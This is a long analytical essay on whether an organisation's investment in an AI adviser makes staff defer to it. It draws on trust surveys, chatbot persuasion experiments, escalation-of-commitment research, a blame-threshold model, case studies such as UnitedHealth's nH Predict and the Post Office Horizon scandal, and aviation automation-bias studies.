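The fake AI never recommended anything, so the experiment did not measure overruling. It also dates from 2023, and people have gained much more experience with AI since. But if people expect this much from a system with a terrible reputation, staff might defer to a cheap AI adviser nearly as much as to an expensive one. Comparing the two would then show little effect of investment, even if staff relied too much on both.

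### Official approval and expert endorsement

Two surveys in the United States tested whether approval by an authority makes people more willing to accept medical AI. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 adults to imagine seeking help for a rash, which an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Each person chose six times between two versions of the visit, which differed at random in features such as the AI's accuracy and whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it. All the visits cost the same, so price could not act as a signal.

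Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 patients pairs of labels for a smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and asked which device they would trust more and which they would rather use. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to or subtracted from the chance that patients chose an option.

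| Feature | Bracic and colleagues: preferred visit | Zhu and colleagues: trusted more | Zhu and colleagues: would rather use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval | 11.1 | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| Endorsement by medical experts | Not tested | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a famous hospital group | 11.1 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 | Not tested | Not tested |
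| A clinician present or checking the result | 18.4 | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Better accuracy | 32.5 | 16.6 | 14.9 |

The accuracy figures are not comparable across the two surveys because the first compared an AI better than a specialist with one worse than a general practitioner, while the second compared a high accuracy rate with a low one.

The Mayo Clinic result comes closest of these to testing the effect of a famous name. Respondents valued the Mayo Clinic's certification as much as the FDA's approval, and 3.4 points more than the local hospital's certification. They may have been responding to prestige, or they may have assumed that the Mayo Clinic is better at evaluating AI. The result also may not apply to a famous developer, because the Mayo Clinic was certifying the system, not selling it.

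Both surveys also gave information about accuracy, but people who can't check an accuracy claim have good reason to care whether a regulator has looked at it. This could explain why approval still raised trust. The results of Zhu and colleagues fit this explanation. Approval raised trust by 25.1 points among people with high health literacy and by 13.6 among those with low. High accuracy also had about twice as much effect on the more literate group. If approval were mainly a shortcut for people who can't follow the numbers, we would expect it to matter more to the less literate group.

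But choosing a system is different from accepting its recommendations. A patient could prefer the FDA-approved AI and still doubt its diagnosis of scabies. Both surveys also questioned the public rather than the clinicians who would overrule the AI. In the first survey, respondents cared more about having a clinician involved than about any single certificate, presumably in part because a clinician could catch the AI's mistakes. If clinicians defer to a system because it has FDA approval, patients get less of that protection than they think.

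Pfeuffer tested a more general kind of endorsement, a traffic-light label that rated a product's trustworthiness. She showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with the label and some without. Better ratings raised trust, willingness to use the products and how much money people thought they were worth. This is the reverse of inferring trustworthiness from price. The ratings did not change people's opinion of the brand. People rated unlabelled products much like those with a middling label, which suggests that they don't treat missing information as a warning.

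### Does experience correct a reputation?

The descriptions and labels gave people a first impression, but people had almost no chance to check it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied how often an assistant was actually right. In their first experiment, 123 students answered questions about physics, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

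The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot persuaded 95 per cent of those for whom it had always been right, 80 per cent of those for whom it had been right half the time, and 61 per cent of those for whom it had always been wrong. In a second experiment, 128 students got no feedback. The corresponding figures were 90, 88 and 89 per cent, so four wrong answers in a row did not detectably reduce the chatbot's influence.

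These figures alone do not measure over-reliance, because the chatbot's last answer was right about half the time and students had little confidence in their own. The third experiment, with 420 students, is a stricter test. Its last question was one the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 per cent, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer, so anyone who switched was over-relying on it. Some students talked with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint stating its answer. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

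| Form of advice | Feedback on earlier answers? | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Feedback made the assistant's record matter, whichever form the advice took. Without feedback, neither difference was statistically significant. Experience can therefore correct an undeserved reputation quickly, but only if people find out when the advice was wrong.

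Feedback also made students more likely to follow the assistant when it was wrong. In the conversations, 67 per cent of those who had seen it proved right four times did so, against 38 per cent of those who had received no feedback. Their trust was reasonable, since the feedback had also shown them that two of their own confident answers were wrong. But a well-earned reputation can therefore make people less likely to catch a system's rare mistakes.

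People's stated opinions of the chatbot didn't always match how they used it. In the second experiment, students rated the chatbot that had always been wrong as incorrect more often than the one that had always been right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally. In the interview experiment, there was a difference in behaviour but no clear difference in stated trust.

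The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Its 263 decision-makers were not told which kind they had, though 94 per cent of those talking to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI. In the first conversation, before either had a track record, GPT-5 persuaded 83 per cent of the people who disagreed with it, and the human advisers persuaded 50 per cent. By the end, after feedback, GPT-5 persuaded 90 per cent of people if it had always been right and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. For the human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

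GPT-5's early lead may have come from better arguments rather than the prestige of AI. Its messages were about four times as long as the humans'. In the third experiment, conversations also persuaded more people than bare hints did (42 per cent against 17 per cent). A sepsis alert is more like a hint than a conversation, so its influence may depend more than a chatbot's on the system's reputation and on the rules for responding to alerts.

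Jones and colleagues did not vary the maker or price of the assistant, so they did not test whether an expensive system's reputation is harder to correct. Their results do suggest that such a reputation would last longest where users rarely learn whether the advice was right. Students in the feedback groups saw the right answer straight after each decision, but a nurse who gives fluids because of an alert may never learn whether the patient had sepsis, even if the patient recovers. Staff could then go on believing for years that the system must be good because it was expensive, without any sunk-cost effect, especially if that belief also discourages them from making the checks that would expose the system's errors.

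## How does an organisation's commitment to a system reach the person who must decide?

Staff may follow an AI adviser that they neither paid for nor admire because their employer has made it difficult or risky to do anything else. The employer's investment explains this only if managers defend a system more strongly when they have invested more in it, and pass that commitment on in a way that changes what a nurse or loan officer does in a particular case.

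### From a contract to a single decision

Suppose a hospital buys an AI adviser that predicts when patients will be ready to go home. The chief executive tells the press that it will shorten stays. The finance department cuts 3,000 patient-days from next year's budget, and each ward gets a target of discharging 90 per cent of its patients by the predicted day. A doctor who wants to keep someone longer has to fill in a form, and the ward manager reviews the forms every week. The doctor can point to the prediction if a patient who went home on time falls and breaks a hip, but has to explain the missed target if a patient who stayed two extra days turns out to have been fine.

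The doctor can feel pressure to follow the system without knowing what it cost. Much of that pressure comes from the savings the hospital has budgeted for, which it could have expected from free software too. The hospital can still gain or lose these savings, so they are not a sunk cost, and managers who protect them aren't necessarily reasoning badly. Investment has an effect of its own only if the same managers would defend the system less if they had spent less on it or someone else had chosen it.

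### Does responsibility make people persist?

The best-known evidence that it does comes from an experiment on escalation of commitment that the psychologist Barry Staw published in 1976. About 240 people imagined running the finances of a company whose income was falling. Some chose which of two product lines would get an extra $10 million, while others read that someone else had already chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which either the chosen line had become profitable while the other kept losing money, or the reverse. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two lines. People gave far more to a failing line if they had picked it themselves.

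The company had already backed the failing line in both versions of the story, so past spending alone can't explain the difference. Staw proposed that people who have chosen badly invest more to show themselves and others that the choice made sense.

Staw's result has not replicated reliably. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers repeated the experiment with 365 Polish speakers and reported in Economics and Business Review (2021) that responsibility made no detectable difference. Participants put more money into whichever line looked more promising. The sample was large enough to give a good chance of detecting even a fairly small effect (0.26 standard deviations). But Białek and colleagues left out a step in which Staw's participants briefly justified their first choice in writing, which may be part of what commits people to it. They also list earlier replications with mixed results, including one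 in which German participants escalated and Chinese participants didn't. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw's result. Some people do seem to escalate under some conditions, but a particular executive may not.

Executives may also persist because other people reward them for it. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that people rated decision-makers who stuck with a prior investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who gave it up. When there had been no prior investment, the ratings were reversed. A manager who stands by a disappointing AI system may therefore be acting rationally to protect their reputation, even if the organisation loses by it.

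### Failing software projects

Keil, Mann and Rai (2000), in *Why Software Projects Escalate*, looked for escalation in real organisations. They sent a survey to 2,231 members of a professional association for information systems auditors, and 579 replied. The researchers asked most of the auditors to describe a troubled project that kept receiving resources after they thought someone should have stopped or redirected it. They asked the others, chosen at random, to describe a completed project that had gone smoothly.

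The auditors' answers implied that 30 to 40 per cent of all such projects escalate to some degree. The escalation lasted 21 months on average. Of the escalated projects, 23 per cent were completed successfully, compared with 84 per cent of the others. Some of that gap was inevitable, because the researchers had asked the second group of auditors to pick projects that went well.

The researchers then tested several explanations by asking whether the auditors had noticed signs of each. An odds ratio of 4 in the table means that the odds that a project had escalated were four times as high when the sign was fully present, after adjusting for project size and, in some cases, a related explanation.

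| Sign that the auditors reported | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| The decision-maker said the project was too near completion to stop | 21.3 |
| The decision-maker hid or softened bad news | 7.3 |
| The decision-maker cited past spending as a reason to continue | 4.2 |
| The decision-maker's career interests conflicted with the organisation's | 3.7 |
| Stopping would have made the decision-maker look bad | 3.6 |
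| The decision-maker had started or repeatedly backed the project | 1.2 (not significant) |

The last row is closest to Staw's idea that people need to justify a choice to themselves, but it did not distinguish the two kinds of project. This may be because executives start and publicly back most projects, good or bad.

The high odds ratios are also hard to interpret. Keil and colleagues studied troubled projects that continued, but they compared them with smooth projects rather than with troubled projects that someone stopped. People on a smooth project have no bad news to hide and no need to argue that it is too late to quit. The table therefore describes what goes on in troubled projects, but we can't use it to identify which of these things kept them going.

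Even so, hidden bad news matters for AI advisers. Keil and colleagues distinguish between a "mum effect", in which staff keep bad news from their superiors, and a "deaf effect", in which superiors ignore the bad news they hear. Each time a nurse overrules a system and turns out to be right, the hospital gets bad news about the system. If managers make such news unwelcome, nurses will overrule the system less often, it will appear to make fewer mistakes, and executives will have less reason to reconsider it.

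Staw's participants and the decision-makers in the survey all had power over the investment, which front-line staff usually lack. An executive's escalation can affect a nurse's decisions only if it changes what the nurse stands to lose.

### What disagreement costs

A simple model shows how much difference this could make. Suppose following bad advice and rejecting good advice each cause a loss of 10, and let p be the probability that the advice is wrong. Following the advice has an expected loss of 10p, and overruling it has an expected loss of 10(1 − p). A person who wants to minimise the expected loss should overrule the advice when p is above a threshold of 0.50.

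Suppose that an employee who overrules the system by mistake is also blamed, which adds 5 to the cost, and that every overruling requires paperwork, which adds 1. The expected cost of overruling rises to 15(1 − p) + 1. This is lower than 10p only when p is above 0.64, which is the new threshold.

More generally, let C be the cost of a wrong decision as the employee feels it, B the blame for a mistaken overruling, F the blame for following wrong advice, and K the cost attached to every overruling. The employee should overrule when

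p > (C + B + K) ÷ (2C + B + F)

| Employee's situation | C | B | F | K | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blame or paperwork | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Paperwork only | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Blame for mistaken overruling only | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Both | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Both, with equal blame for following wrong advice | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Both, and each overruling also costs 4 in lost bonus | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.80 |
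| Both, but the employee feels only a tenth of the harm | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.64 changes the decision only when the chance that the advice is wrong falls between those two values. In 100 cases where that chance is 60 per cent, an employee with a threshold of 0.50 overrules the advice every time and makes about 40 mistakes, while one with a threshold of 0.64 follows it every time and makes about 60. The second employee knows the odds and accepts a worse result for the patient or customer because following the advice is better for the employee. This isn't automation bias, and the employee may have checked every case carefully.

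Fear of blame for a mistaken overruling can never push the threshold all the way to 1, because someone who is certain that the advice is wrong has no reason to fear such blame. Paperwork can, because the form takes just as long to fill in however certain the employee is. Once the burden it adds to every overruling reaches C + F, an employee who minimises their own losses won't reject even advice that they know to be wrong. In the last row of the table, a trivial amount of paperwork is enough, because the employee hardly feels the harm.

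A higher threshold for overruling can also look like good judgement. As staff stop overruling in the more doubtful cases, the overrulings that remain are right more often, even though total errors have risen.

This model does not include the price of the system. Investment matters only if it leads managers to change B, F or K, for example by adding a form because they have promised the board a high rate of agreement. None of the studies and cases below measured whether organisations that spend more make such changes more often, but some show how large the penalties for disagreement can be.

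### How jurors assign blame

In medicine, part of the blame comes from courts. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, in which 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a patient's brain bleed although an AI system had correctly flagged the scan as abnormal. The patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag, and in the other, both before and after seeing it.

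Nearly 75 per cent of jurors found that the radiologist who had read the scan once had failed in their duty of care. For the radiologist who had read it twice and honestly disagreed with the system, the figure was 53 per cent, still a majority. If we assume that B is proportional to these percentages and set it at 5 for one reading, it falls to about 3.5 for two, which lowers the threshold only from 0.64 to 0.62.

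A more important factor in the model is whether doctors face less blame for the same mistake when they agree with the AI. In an earlier experiment with the same hypothetical case, the team found that jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable for missing the bleed if the AI had missed it too. This makes F smaller than B in the model, which pushes doctors towards following the AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". He added that patients then bear the anxiety, discomfort and expense of unnecessary follow-up.

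A 2021 experiment had already cast doubt on the idea that rejecting AI advice is the cautious choice. Researchers gave a representative sample of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended a standard or nonstandard drug dose, the physician accepted or rejected it, and the patient was always harmed (Medical Xpress, 2021). The usual view had been that doctors could limit their liability by rejecting nonstandard advice. Stremitzer, a co-author, told Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that people seem to trust AI more than that view assumed.

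These experiments support the assumption that mistaken overruling attracts extra blame, but they don't fully reflect how malpractice claims are resolved. Most claims end in private settlements, and real jurors hear experts and deliberate together. The radiology experiments also concern only missed bleeds. A radiologist who wrongly rejects an AI's all-clear will usually order an unnecessary scan, which is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit than brain damage from a missed bleed. Liability may therefore make doctors defer to an AI's alarms much more than to its all-clears.

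These experiments did not vary the price or maker of the AI, but the team's earlier work suggests how prestige could matter. Jurors were more lenient toward doctors when they learned the AI's error rates, presumably because they had otherwise imagined a more accurate system. A famous name might lead jurors to imagine an even better one, which would give doctors more to fear from overruling it. This would be easy to test by changing one line of the story.

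### When employers require staff to use AI

An employer can also discourage disagreement directly, by requiring staff to use AI. The effect on overruling depends on what counts as use. If a bank requires loan officers to open the system's report before they decide, an officer who disagrees with the report loses only the time spent reading it. If managers count how many recommendations each officer accepts, every overruling lowers the officer's score, and the requirement has the same kind of effect as a larger K.

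Staff may not be sure whether a rule is an order or a recommendation. Beebe, the UC Davis nurse, felt obliged to do a blood test that her hospital said it only recommended. If staff aren't confident that they may ignore a recommendation, it can make them as reluctant to overrule the system as an order would.

None of the experiments or surveys described so far compared employees who must use AI with employees who may choose, so any claim that mandates suppress dissent is inferred from how people respond to blame and targets in general. A useful study would assign the requirement at random, hold the system's accuracy constant, and count both right and wrong overrulings. Counting both matters because a mandate could reduce errors as well as overrulings if it led sceptical staff to consult an accurate system.

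### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth concerns this kind of pressure. In 2023 the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth over nH Predict, a system that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The subsidiary used it for Medicare Advantage plans, which are government-funded private insurance for older Americans. According to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that the companies breached the insurance contract by using nH Predict to make adverse coverage decisions. They also allege that employees had targets for keeping patients' care close to the predicted length.

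If such targets existed, their details would matter a great deal. Suppose the system predicts a stay of 17 days and an employee may not depart from any prediction by more than 5 per cent. That leaves less than a day, so the employee effectively has no power to overrule. If the limit applied to the average of all the employee's cases, they could approve an extra week for one patient, but only by cutting other patients' stays or by having enough cases to dilute the difference. (These figures are only an illustration and do not come from the lawsuit.)

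In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, filed on 4 September 2026, UnitedHealth Group rejects the plaintiffs' account and denies any liability. It admits that Lokken entered hospital in May 2022, that his records show a fractured leg and ankle, and that it did not pay for the services he received after it denied coverage.

The court has dismissed most of the original claims but let those based on the terms of the insurance contract continue. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records, including some on whether it designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement, as reported in Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) later gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to disclose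 expert evidence supporting a class action. When UnitedHealth filed its September answer, the court had not certified a class, and the allegations about targets remained unproven.

Even if the plaintiffs proved all their allegations, that would not show that spending on nH Predict made anyone defer to it. An insurer saves money when it pays for fewer days of care, whatever it spent on the software. Internal records could help distinguish commitment to the system from a desire to save money. Managers committed to the system would discourage departures from its predictions in both directions, while managers who mainly wanted to save money would object to stays longer than predicted and welcome shorter ones.

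### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the UK Post Office, recorded transactions and calculated how much money each branch should have. It was not an AI adviser and did not recommend decisions. But the Post Office treated the shortfalls Horizon showed as real losses and held subpostmasters, who ran the local branches, responsible for them. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 because of the defective software.

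A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Williams concluded that senior and less senior Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"*. Yet the Post Office maintained that the system was accurate. Williams also found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

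The subpostmasters could see that something was wrong, but they had no authority to reject Horizon's figures. The Post Office's investigators, lawyers and managers had that authority, and they suffered little of the harm when the system was wrong. They were closer to the last row of the threshold table than to a nurse at a bedside. Trusting the figures is the easiest choice for someone who bears a tenth of the harm and faces even modest blame for disagreeing.

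The Post Office's prosecutions may have had more to do with this than its contract with Fujitsu. Once it had helped to convict people using Horizon's records, admitting an error in a new case would have raised doubts about the old ones, and each further conviction would have made the admission harder. This escalation is a plausible reading of the events, but the inquiry has yet to publish the findings that would test it. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists the inquiry's subjects, which include what executives knew, how the Post Office prosecuted people and whether its culture contributed, but the first volume dealt with compensation and the human impact. In mid-2026, Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date for the rest and described even that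 as very unlikely. The police were also waiting for the full report before recommending any charges.

### Staff who overruled anyway in Allegheny County

People sometimes overrule a system even when they need approval to do so. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help child-welfare hotline staff decide which calls to investigate. It gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home was high enough, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated.

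The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong data into some of the scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to see whether staff noticed the errors. They calculated the correct scores for 11,802 cases and compared them with the scores staff had seen.

Staff investigated 66 per cent of the cases that carried the mandatory label, and so rejected it about a third of the time. When the fault had produced the label by mistake, they investigated 57 per cent. They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the others. These decisions seem to have been good. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated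 children whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated children in the same range.

The tool still influenced staff. Before it arrived, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards 71 per cent. The 57 per cent figure for mistaken labels could also reflect some over-reliance. But many of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since a case just short of the mandatory level can still be worrying. Staff were investigating about 45 per cent of cases overall.

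De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff didn't simply follow the tool. Staff had heard the call, had learned to do the job without a score, and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the score wasn't. This would have made them more confident that a particular score was wrong, which in the model means a higher p.

The incentives may also have been weaker than they looked, because a supervisor who approves a decision shares responsibility for it. If getting approval takes the employee 1 unit of effort but reduces the blame for a mistake from 5 to 2, the threshold is 0.59, slightly lower than the 0.60 that applies with full blame and no approval. The county also had limited capacity to investigate cases, so following a doubtful label took time away from another family, which was a reason not to follow it.

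The researchers could not vary any of these conditions, and they did not measure what the tool cost or how staff saw the county's commitment to it. The case does show that official backing and a formal barrier are not enough to produce blind deference.

### MD Anderson and IBM Watson

Organisations sometimes give up on expensive systems, as the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston did with the Oncology Expert Advisor. The center began working on it with IBM in 2012, using IBM's Watson technology to recommend cancer treatments and clinical trials. The project cost about $62 million over more than four years. According to CIO, a technology magazine, almost $40 million of this went to IBM and more than $21 million to the consultancy PwC, nearly all of it without the approval of the university's board.

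*IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes the university's auditors, who found that the Oncology Expert Advisor was not in clinical use as of September 2016 and that IBM had stopped supporting it. Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* reports that the hospital had also moved to a new patient records system, and that nobody had updated the Oncology Expert Advisor to work with it.

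The auditors examined procurement and did not judge whether the system gave good advice, so this does not prove that people stayed willing to overrule the system after $62 million had been spent on it. Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* reports that IBM called the pilot a success. In Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, a university spokeswoman said the university was inviting proposals from new partners and had not excluded the old ones, so it had not given up on the idea.

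MD Anderson may have escalated its commitment even though it later stopped the project. The projects in Keil and colleagues' survey also ended or changed direction eventually, on average 21 months after an auditor would have intervened. The published findings on procurement aren't enough to tell whether MD Anderson persisted too long or stopped at a sensible point.

But the incentives had changed by the time the project's problems became public. A new records system had made the old software less useful, and auditors were asking who had approved the payments. The magazine CIO linked the fallout to the resignation of the cancer center's president, Ronald DePinho. Umphres's participants admired people who stuck with an investment, but outside scrutiny can make persistence riskier for an executive than quitting. Unlike nurses with a sepsis alert or hotline staff with a mandatory label, the doctors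 had no recommendations to overrule in routine care, because the system was not in clinical use.

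## What do cockpit studies show about pilots who follow faulty automation?

Pilots bear far more of the harm from a bad decision than an insurance reviewer or a hotline worker does, because they are on the aircraft. If they still follow faulty automation, blame and targets can't fully explain deference.

Research on automation bias began in aviation partly because the industry automated so early. The first autopilots appeared less than ten years after the first powered flight, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) described how, by the late 1980s, the pilot had largely become a manager who watched displays for deviations that reliable computers had made very rare. People are bad at watching for rare events, especially when tired, and the foundation linked numerous accidents and near accidents to this weakness.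 Aviation also had simulators, in which researchers could plant a fault and know the right response.

### Students with and without an automated aid

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a study that Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) called the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students each "flew" eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed a waypoint on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone.

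Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events where the aid worked | 83.0 | 71.9 |
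| Events missed, of the 6 where the aid was silent | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.9 | No directives given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong directives. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six wrong directives, and only one followed none.

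Yet the aid improved performance overall. It prevented about 11 errors per person on the events where it worked, and caused about six on the others. If people kept making errors at these rates, and all errors were equally harmful, the aid would become useless only when it failed on about one event in five. In the experiment it failed on 12 in 100. (The gap on the silent events may also look larger than it was, because Skitka counted any response to them, even the wrong button, as noticing the event.)

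The students followed the aid without believing it was perfect. On average, they estimated that it notified them correctly 81 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Those who said that it made them more accurate, or that it let them off-load responsibility, followed more of its wrong directives (correlations of around 0.6). Those who gave higher estimates of how often it was wrong followed fewer wrong directives (r = −0.44). In the discussion, Skitka interprets this last correlation the opposite way, as if students who trusted the aid more made fewer errors, but a higher estimate of the aid's failures surely means less trust.

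### A false engine fire

Students have less training than pilots and less reason to care about a simulated aircraft. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes a study of professional pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. As the pilots prepared, the researchers reminded them that an engine fire would show up on five other indicators besides the computer's alert message. During the flight, the computer falsely reported an engine fire.

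Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, according to Aviation Today. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

Shutting down an engine because of a single message is sometimes reasonable. If ignoring a real fire does 50 times as much harm as shutting down a healthy engine, a pilot with no time to check should shut the engine down whenever the chance of a fire is above about 2 per cent. But these pilots had other indicators in front of them, and they broke a rule they endorsed.

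Mosier and colleagues also found that when pilots explained their decisions, they tended to remember cues that had not been there. A pilot may therefore honestly report other signs of fire without having seen any. This is a problem for any organisation that uses written reasons or interviews to find out whether its staff check a system's advice. Making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change it.

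Aviation Today cites a separate study in which 75 per cent of crews whose checklists automatically sensed the aircraft's condition shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of those with paper checklists. The automatic equipment presumably cost more, but it also did more of the diagnosis for the crew, which explains the difference more simply than price does.

### Does a second crew member help?

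Airliners have two pilots, so one might catch what the other misses. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The pilot in each pair handled the controls. The co-pilot also had to watch for events while doing multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

The pairs did no better than the students who worked alone. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. If two people each missed 31 per cent of the events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time, or about 0.6 of the six. With 48 crews of each kind, the study could have been too small to detect a slight benefit, but an improvement that large would probably have shown up. The second person was therefore not acting as an independent check, perhaps because each relied on the other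 or because both relied on the aid. In a parallel study, two-person crews of professional pilots made the same errors, but no pilots flew alone for comparison.

Skitka also varied the students' training. Those who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed 2.59 wrong directives on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students they must verify every directive had no significant effect, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each one. No form of training reduced the number of missed events.

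### Attention, workload and a good record

The most influential explanation of these errors comes from *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010). People have limited attention, and when several tasks compete for it, they shift it away from the one the automation seems to be handling. Because the automation is usually right, skipping a check usually does no harm, and they become more likely to skip the next one. They may then miss a problem that the system fails to flag, or follow a wrong instruction without confirming it. A visible failure can interrupt this cycle, but such failures are rare in highly reliable systems. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are vulnerable as well as novices, and that simple practice does not solve the problem.

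People can also look at the right display and still make a bad decision. They can stop a check halfway, notice contradictory information and discount it, or look at it without taking it in.

Skitka's first experiment only partly fits this account. The students had several tasks at once, and they stopped watching the gauges. But those with the aid found the work no easier than those without it did, and they followed most of its wrong directives even though they underestimated its reliability. So people can defer to a system that has made mistakes and that they don't believe is error-free.

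It is also reasonable to pay somewhat less attention to a system that is rarely wrong. Suppose a check takes five seconds. If the system is wrong 6 per cent of the time, a person who checks everything finds an error, on average, for every 83 seconds of checking. If it is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, finding an error takes 83 minutes of checking. That may still be worthwhile in a cockpit, but somebody with other urgent work might understandably stop.

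If investment buys greater accuracy, staff will see fewer failures and check less. An employer that expects the system to save labour may also cut jobs, leaving the remaining staff with more tasks competing for their attention. A high price or a famous maker could raise trust from the start. Skitka's correlations suggest that this would matter, because students who believed more strongly in the aid followed more of its wrong directives.

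None of these experiments varied what the system cost, who made it or how committed the participants' employer was to it. They show that people can follow faulty automation without any of the pressures an investment might create. Such errors in a hospital with an expensive AI adviser would therefore be weak evidence that the expense caused them.

A small change to existing methods would be enough to test the effect of cost. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026), for example, examines how different kinds of errors by an aid affect people's trust and dependence as they try to keep simulated drones from colliding. In a similar task, researchers could tell half the participants that the aid cost $5,000 and the other half that the same aid cost $5 million.

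### Airbus, Boeing and the pilot's authority

People's willingness to overrule a system matters only if its design lets them. Kahn and colleagues compare the two main makers of large airliners. Airbus builds "hard" limits into its flight controls, which stop the pilot from taking the aircraft beyond its safe range. Boeing has traditionally used "soft" limits, which warn the pilot but can be overridden. The two makers thus take opposite positions on whether the pilot or the system should have the final say, although these limits differ from an AI adviser in that they act on the aircraft instead of recommending a decision.

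Both manufacturers have good safety records, so neither approach is clearly better. Each has also had accidents that can't be explained simply by pilots trusting automation too much.

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to help prevent stalls, in which the wings lose lift. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Pilots could override it, but the ability to override a system is much less useful to someone who doesn't know what the system is doing, and Boeing had not explained MCAS to them properly. The crews tried to counteract the software rather than deferring to it, but investigators found that they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

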